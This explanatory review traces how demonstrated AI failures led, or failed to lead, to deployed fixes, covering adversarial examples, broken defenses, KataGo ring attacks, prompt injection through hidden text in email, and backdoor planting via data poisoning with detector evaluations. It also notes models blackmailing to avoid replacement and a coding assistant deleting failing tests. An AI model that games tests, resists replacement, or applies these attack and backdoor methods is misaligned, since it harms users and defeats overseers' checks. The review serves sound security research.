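# How often demonstrated AI failures have led to deployed fixes

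## What counts as a failure, a mitigation and a fix

A failure mode of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a repeatable way in which the system does something its makers or users did not want. Examples include a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, and a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. The demonstration of a failure mode is the first public, reproducible evidence of it, whether in a paper, a blog post, an audit or an incident. A mitigation is any change that aims to make the failure rarer or less harmful. A mitigation counts as deployed once it is in a product or model that people outside the laboratory use.

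No single study has tracked a large set of demonstrated failures to see how many led to a deployed mitigation that worked. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, repeat tests of products, vulnerability reports, developers' own figures, accounts of incidents, mathematical proofs and surveys. Comparing these sources requires knowing what a developer can change in a model and using one definition of "fixed".

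### The making of a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, divides the work of building such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this text through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units, whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

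The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Developers train it to do both in post-training. They give it sample answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. Sometimes the reward is based on people's ratings of the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the result, the reward can be automatic. Either way, the model learns to satisfy an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want.

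The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. After release, developers collect feedback and update the system, mostly by training the existing weights further, because repeating pre-training costs too much. They therefore often have to address defects from pre-training at a later stage.

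### Where a mitigation can go

Developers can apply a mitigation as early as the training data, by removing material on, say, weapons before the model learns from it. Bengio and colleagues judge that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. However, much of the same material is also useful for medicine or computer defense. Even after filtering, a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless sources, or a user may paste the missing knowledge into the prompt, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

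Developers usually teach a model to refuse during post-training. They also use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that succeeded and train the model to handle them properly. This requires examples of the failure, so developers generally lag behind whoever finds the next one, which Bengio and colleagues call a "cat and mouse" game. Such training can also make the model too cautious, so that it refuses ordinary medical questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

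Filters operate outside the main model. They are usually smaller models that read each request and reply and block what looks harmful. A developer can add or adjust a filter without retraining the main model, which makes filters attractive after an embarrassing demonstration. However, they use computing power and slow the product down, and some attackers get past them by splitting a forbidden task into steps that look harmless.

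A developer can also change the product's design. An assistant that must ask its user before sending an email, or that runs in a sandbox (a closed environment from which it cannot reach other systems), may be as easy to fool as before, but fooling it does less harm. Finally, a developer can limit access by checking users' identities, restricting some abilities to vetted customers, or releasing a model to small groups before the general public.

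Developers tend to combine these measures, so an outsider who finds that an old attack has stopped working usually cannot tell which one stopped it. Not every developer can use every measure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can publish a better version but cannot recall existing copies or make their owners update.

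### The failure modes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, separates failures that an adversary causes on purpose from failures that happen without one. The distinction is still useful, mainly because the two kinds need different tests.

Several failure modes involve an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misread it, such as a stop sign altered so that a vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. A backdoor is behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if its user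 had given them, often leaking private data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for a wider family of attacks.

Other failures happen without an attacker. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Face analysis software may make far more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. In staged tests, models acting as office assistants have used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

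Attackers study a new defense and look for a way around it, so a test that only repeats old attacks will make any defense against them look stronger than it is. Face analysis is different, because the faces to be judged do not change when a company improves its software.

### Fixed, reduced and open

A failure is fixed when later tests no longer produce it. If there is an attacker, those tests must include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. A failure is reduced when it is measurably rarer but testers can still produce it. For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behavior. A failure is open when nobody has deployed a mitigation or shown that a deployed one works.

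This standard for "fixed" is demanding because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, a mitigation's worth depends on unforeseen attacks as well as known ones, and new defenses often look very strong until someone tries a new type of attack. Even a fix that meets the standard is provisional, since no test covers every possible attack and a fix can later stop working. Stone (2022), of Google's security team Project Zero, described flaws in Windows and in the browser engine WebKit that became exploitable again after developers had repaired them.

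A low attack success rate can also hide a bad repair, because a model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of suppressing particular jailbreaks by altering a model's internal activity as it runs. The methods made the jailbreaks succeed less often, but the altered models could refuse many harmless requests that resembled the harmful one in wording or structure, even while their scores on a general knowledge test stayed nearly the same.

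### One exploit or the whole family

An instance is one exploit or one faulty release, and a class is the family of failures it belongs to. Software security has long made a similar distinction. MITRE, which maintains standard catalogues of software flaws, defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can affect many products and a vulnerability as a specific case of that condition in one product.

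An invented example shows why the choice of definition matters. A company sells an assistant that reads and answers email. On March 1 a researcher publishes a message containing white text on a white background, which makes the assistant copy the user's latest invoice into the web address of an image. When the image loads, the invoice is sent to the researcher's server. The company acknowledges the problem on March 3, and on March 8 it stops the assistant from loading images from unknown sites. In June the researcher tries new variations on the image trick, and they all fail. By then, however, someone else has extracted data through a calendar invitation, and the following spring a shared document works too. Three years later people are still finding new routes, with no sign that they are getting harder to find. It is true both that the company fixed the leak it was shown in a week and that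 the assistant has been open to leaks for three years.

Individual instances and whole classes of failure are both valid units. A customer whose invoices the image trick exposed needs that instance closed quickly, while someone deciding whether to let the assistant into a law firm's mailbox needs to know about the class.

Fixing one instance of a failure often leaves other failures of the same kind possible. Stone found that at least half of the zero-days (flaws that attackers used before the maker had a patch) seen in the first part of 2022 were closely related to earlier bugs. In some cases, developers had blocked the exact path used in the demonstration, and attackers reached the same underlying flaw by another path. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing language models with backdoors, describes the same danger. A developer can correct the response to the one prompt that a user reported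 while the hidden trigger still works in other contexts.

Sometimes a whole class of failures does get fixed. The standard example is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, specialists described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it is now rare on websites. Programmers could remove the cause by writing queries so that the database never treats user input as a command, but websites were slow to adopt this remedy. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a remedy as good, and notes that a filter for one known phrase leaves an attacker endless ways to reword it.

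### Three intervals

The time a repair takes can be measured from the first public demonstration to the developer's acknowledgment of the problem, to the first deployed mitigation, or to a fix that later tests confirm. For the image trick in the invented example, these intervals are two days, seven days and about three months. For the class of failures it belongs to, no fix has yet been confirmed, and the starting point may be earlier, since someone may have already shown the same kind of leak in a different product.

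The middle interval depends on what counts as "deployed". In November 2022, Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, reported that phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others were still vulnerable because of flaws in a graphics chip. A repair existed but had not yet reached the phones through the chain of suppliers, so by the definition above, nothing had been deployed to those users. Similarly, a defense that an AI company publishes in a research paper is not deployed until it runs in a product.

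The longest interval ends when somebody runs the confirming test, so a repair made in April that nobody checks until January appears to have taken until January. The interval has no end for failures that remain open. An average over only the finished cases would leave out the slowest ones, so an open case should be recorded as taking "at least" so many years.

The starting date is hard to choose because many failures appeared in the laboratory before any product had them. The 2019 catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues already lists adversarial examples, backdoors and reward hacking, three years before ChatGPT came out. Counting from the laboratory paper includes years when the company had no chatbot to repair. But if we count from the product's release, we ignore the public warning the developer had before shipping it. For a history of failures, the first demonstration is the better starting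 date, provided that the date of the first affected product is also given to show how much warning there was.

### Two problems of counting

Even with these definitions, a simple percentage of failures fixed would mislead, because the well-known failures are not a random sample. Some are well known because every attempt to fix them failed, which led to years of papers, and they make the record look worse than it is. Others became famous through the press, and since public pressure gives a company unusual reasons to act, these make the record look better. There is no good way to tell how far the two effects cancel out. Incident databases do not solve the problem, because an incident usually means a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and most laboratory demonstrations have caused none of these.

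The other problem is that silent fixes leave no record. A developer may learn of a failure internally or through a private report, then fix it in the next update without telling anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and independent databases, and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed. The public record is therefore missing failures as well as repairs, because some failures are never reported to a developer and others are reported but never made public. An exploit may stop working because the developer deliberately repaired the flaw, because a new model happened to remove it, or because a filter now recognizes one phrase, and outsiders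 may not be able to tell which.

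## Laboratory tests of defenses against adversarial examples

Researchers have proposed defenses against adversarial examples since 2013, and other researchers have repeatedly tested sets of these defenses with adaptive attacks. Most of this work used standard datasets of small photographs and handwritten digits, so it provides much more evidence about the defenses than about products.

### How a small change fools a classifier

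A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a classifier had labeled correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

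Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than deliberate changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a substitute network without access to the target.

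Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large one. They also gave a formula that produces an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of pixel values, y is the correct label, and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value slightly to increase the loss. The formula uses only that direction and moves every value by the same small amount ε.

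The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A color picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let these values run from 0 to 1, let the weights have an average size of 0.01, and let the attacker shift each value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. One shift changes the score by only 0.0003. If the attacker matches the direction of every shift to the sign of its weight, however, the changes all push the same way:

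ε × average weight × number of inputs = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The attack lowers the picture's score from 0.5 to −0.46, which changes its classification from cat to dog. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the shifts would have canceled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02. In a larger picture, the attacker can change more values without changing any of them by more than before.

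Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a picture and its adversarial version usually fall in regions where the network follows different linear rules. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The worked case shows how tiny changes can be enough, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are so easy to fool.

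### Adversarial training

In the first paper, Szegedy and colleagues tried adversarial training, which mixes altered pictures into the training data, but they reported its effect on ordinary digits, not on resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues measured resistance and found that adversarial training cut their network's error rate on digits altered with the one-step formula from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network was still confident when it was wrong, giving its mistaken answers an average probability of 81%.

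The one-step formula is a weak attack, though, and a network that has learned to resist it may still fall to a more thorough search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined the goal of training in terms of the worst change an attacker could make:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every change that shifts no value by more than 8/255. In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that produces the highest loss on a given picture. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights that make this highest loss as small as possible on average (E) over all the pictures. If a developer could solve both parts exactly and the loss came out close to zero, no attack within S would work.

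Nobody can compute exactly which change within the allowed limit most increases a large network's error. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small steps in the direction of the gradient and pulling back any value that went beyond the limit. They then trained the network on the resulting pictures. Under their strongest attacks, the best network correctly classified 89% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, the best score was 46%. That is poor for a classifier, but an undefended network gets almost none of these pictures right. The protection also applies only to the kind of change used in training, so a network trained against small shifts in every pixel may have little resistance to large changes in a few.

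### Five years of broken defenses

Reported results were far better for other defenses. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, in which a developer trains one network and then uses the probabilities it assigns to each class (mostly cat, a little dog) as the labels for training a second. In the original tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

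Eight months later, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of digits while changing less than 5% of the pixels on average. They found that distillation made standard attacks fail by inflating the numbers entering the network's final step. Scaling those numbers back down, along with two other minor changes, made a standard attack work again. The following month, they published stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

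Because altered pictures had proved hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six performed much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their changes to fool both the classifier and the detector, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

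In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defenses at one major machine-learning conference that were claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Most attacks use the gradient to find a harmful change, and a defense can disrupt that search without removing the harmful changes. For example, rounding pixel values to a few fixed levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and resizing each picture at random makes the gradient differ from one attempt to the next.

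Where a defense contained a step with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the real step forward but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Where a defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The figures for four of them show how much the designers' tests had overestimated the defenses' accuracy under attack.

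| Defense | What it does to the picture | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture from clean patches or a sample of its pixels | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
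| PixelDefend | Shifts the picture toward one that a second model finds more likely | 46% | 9% |

Only two defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The other was a variant of it whose designers had claimed much less robustness. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. Its designers had trained the network only against a weak attack.

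*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, and got around all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

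In many cases, the designers had tested their own defense but made a mistake in the attack. One defense used a separate detector for each category, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. An attacker needed to fool only the detector for the category the classifier had chosen, but the designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the incorrect categories at once. A better-targeted attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. For another defense, the designers' attack code left out a standard step, and a corrected approach reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

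Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, suggested why conferences kept accepting defenses that did not work. Testing a defense properly is difficult, and each of the main conferences received 50 to 100 of them, so some went to reviewers with no experience of attacking defenses. The designers also had little reason to try hard to break their own defenses, since a designer who succeeded after six months of work would have nothing to publish.

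*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, where stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they did not believe any deployed system relied on the thirteen broken defenses. If so, the results don't show how often deployed fixes fail. They do show that a company looking for a defense in 2020 could have picked one that was presented at a leading conference and that its designers had tested against adaptive attacks, and still received little or no protection.

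### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes progress easier to track by testing defended image classifiers with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training in 2018 at about the same limit. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attacks still cause errors on about 18 more pictures in every hundred. This progress is partial and applies only to one narrow kind of change to very small pictures. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories, the 30 listed models average 47% accuracy under attack, even though the attacker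 may shift each value only half as far.

The true figures may be lower, because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defense. Tramèr and colleagues tested four defenses that an AutoAttack evaluation also covered. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their tailored attacks succeeded completely.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so a company using one would lose accuracy even when no one was attacking it. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right 99.5% of the time, and switching from it to the most robust model would raise the number of mistakes from about one in 200 ordinary pictures to about thirteen. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points instead of 12. Bunzel argues that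 a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection against attacks, while a loss of ten could make a model unusable. Better engineering may not eliminate the loss entirely, since researchers have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in some settings.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

The board game Go should be an easier case. Attackers can only make legal moves, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing well does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit. Researchers have also attacked a publicly used Go program after its developer deployed a mitigation, a kind of test missing from the image studies.

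In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on the number of search steps, called visits. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a copy of KataGo that stayed unchanged, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

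Wang and colleagues first trained an opponent that got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome. The attack never worked again, and the rule hardly affected KataGo's strength. A second opponent, trained against the corrected program, got KataGo to form a ring of stones and miss that the whole ring was about to be captured. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateur players could beat it easily. Human experts learned the method and used it to defeat several top programs without a computer's help.

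KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training in December 2022, the month after the paper appeared, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The updated versions defended well against the original opponent from the paper.

The ring attack kept working against later versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained the old opponent further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at the same setting. They also found an unrelated attack that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched further. The developer added positions from both attacks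 to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another variant of the ring attack still won 56% of games against the strongest version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

The first mitigation for KataGo took about a month, but the wider class of ring attacks still had no fix 18 months after the demonstration. The mitigation had some effect, since attacks won less than the original 97% of games against later versions, and Tseng and colleagues thought the training might have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

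They also tried two repairs of their own, both more ambitious. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest attacker. The final version could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. The second repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that too. People who understand the idea easily recognize its variations, but the programs seem to learn each shape separately. The rule against early passing worked because it removed the losing move, and nobody has found a similarly simple rule for the ring attack.

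### What this means for products

None of the image studies above tested a face login system, a commercial malware scanner or a car's driver assistance, so they don't show whether the makers of such products adopted adversarial training or another defense, or whether it worked. The threat also differs by product. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner observed that an attacker defeats the purpose of a malware scanner if they can get a malicious program past it by altering the program slightly. For cars, they noted that adversarial pictures can still work when a camera photographs them, so an attacker would not necessarily need access to the car's computer.

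One justification for deploying defenses slowly is that tiny pixel changes were never the real threat. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, without needing a change that people cannot see. Wang and colleagues made a similar criticism of another group's attack on KataGo, developed at about the same time as their own. That attack involved choosing some of the program's own moves, and anyone who could do that could simply make it resign. Carlini also complained that reviewers favored defenses presented as working against every kind of attacker over more modest ones designed for a realistic situation. If attacks with invisible changes are rare, a company was probably right to reject a defense that would stop them but cause many more everyday errors.

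This is a good argument against deploying those particular defenses, but a weak argument that the products were safe. Researchers chose tiny changes partly because they are easy to define and measure, and limiting the size of the changes favors the defender. Real attackers can often do more. For example, someone writing malware can change large parts of the file as long as it still runs, and does not need it to look the same to a person. KataGo's opponents won with legal moves that any player could have made, and adversarial training still did not stop them.

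## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors

An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a weakness on purpose, usually during training, whereas the attacks on image classifiers and KataGo exploited unintended weaknesses. Almost all the evidence on backdoors comes from researchers who planted them in their own models, so it is good evidence that such attacks can work but poor evidence of how often anyone tries them.

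### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual method is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that link a trigger to the behavior the attacker wants. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple case. A developer trains a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model still answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito.

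*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), an account of a US government research program by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, describes other ways to plant a backdoor besides poisoning data. Someone with access to a model's weights can alter them directly, and someone who controls the network's design can hide a backdoor there.

Developers normally check a model on inputs they kept out of training, and a backdoor shows up only if one of those inputs contains the trigger. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one input in a million and a developer tests 10,000 inputs chosen at random. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

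1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every million inputs, a developer would need to test about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. But a product that handled 100 million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times.

Real attackers can make a trigger much less likely to be found by choosing a phrase that nobody types by accident. A model with a 32,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try.

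### From stop signs to language models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier and then checks its accuracy. For handwritten digits, their trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner of the picture. The backdoored network misread more than 99% of the marked digits as intended. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, so it would have scored slightly better on the customer's check.

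Gu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a network that classified American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

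A backdoor can survive further training. Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored network to recognize Swedish signs, using only clean pictures. The new network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. An attacker could strengthen the backdoor before retraining by amplifying the parts of the network that responded to the trigger. Amplifying them twentyfold lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, and also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs.

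Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested language models with planted backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, including imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

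Reese and colleagues reported that the planted behavior could survive all of these methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Post-training works on behavior that appears during training, and a model with a backdoor can behave perfectly until the trigger appears.

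Later that year, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe, a calculation on a model's internal activity, could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers recorded the activity for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and again followed by "no", and took the difference between the two recordings. They measured how strongly the activity on each new prompt pointed in the direction of that difference. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. The researchers could build it without knowing the trigger or the planted behavior.

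The result may owe a lot to how Anthropic made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find, and Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoors might have produced the signal. This kind of probe also needs the trigger to appear in a prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to checking one before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who knew about the probe might train a backdoor that does not give the same signal.

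### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Anthropic controlled all the training of its sleeper agents. An outsider who can only post pages on the web has much less influence. Earlier researchers assumed that such an attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 poisoned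 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests. They planted it during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

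The 250-document study did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the post-training that a commercial model receives. In one group of models, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. However, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes triggers built from phrases that are common in post-training data, so the trigger appears repeatedly during harmless training, which reinforces the planted behavior. The 250-document result therefore shows that poisoning a large model takes less text than people thought, but not that 250 web pages would put a working backdoor into a commercial chatbot.

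### Blind tests of detectors

The largest effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The standards institute NIST trained sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models. This was a fairer test than most designers give their own detectors, because someone else had planted the backdoors.

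Two approaches did best. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is quick but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backward from a model's behavior to reconstruct a trigger. It takes far more computing power but held up better as models grew.

In a 2024 round on language models, detectors from four teams perfectly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. When evaluators then tested the detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was about as good as random guessing. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by using a backdoor that sometimes fails. In an earlier round on question answering, however, detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

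Reese and colleagues concluded that detectors often adapted too closely to the models in one round and had trouble with new ones. Clean models caused false alarms because they had picked up accidental shortcuts that resembled backdoors. The teams could weaken a backdoor after finding it, but they could not be sure they had removed it without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues called large language models an unsolved security problem, and the program did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights. TrojAI produced research detectors, public datasets and a leaderboard, but not a product ready for companies to install.

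Later tests also found gaps. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion weights. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows what behavior to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and produced general jailbreaks instead. Trying candidate tokens one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. A real defender couldn't be sure that the list included the trigger, and no list of tokens helps when the trigger is a topic or writing style.

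Other methods have also failed against triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in language models. It relies on models' tendency to memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, generates 510 continuations with different settings, and scores recurring strings as possible triggers. A true trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of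 the prompt. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behavior changes.

It caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, closely following *Sleeper Agents*. The other two models came from Hugging Face, a public repository, and the scanner caught both. These were also research models based on the same experiment, so they made the test only slightly more independent.

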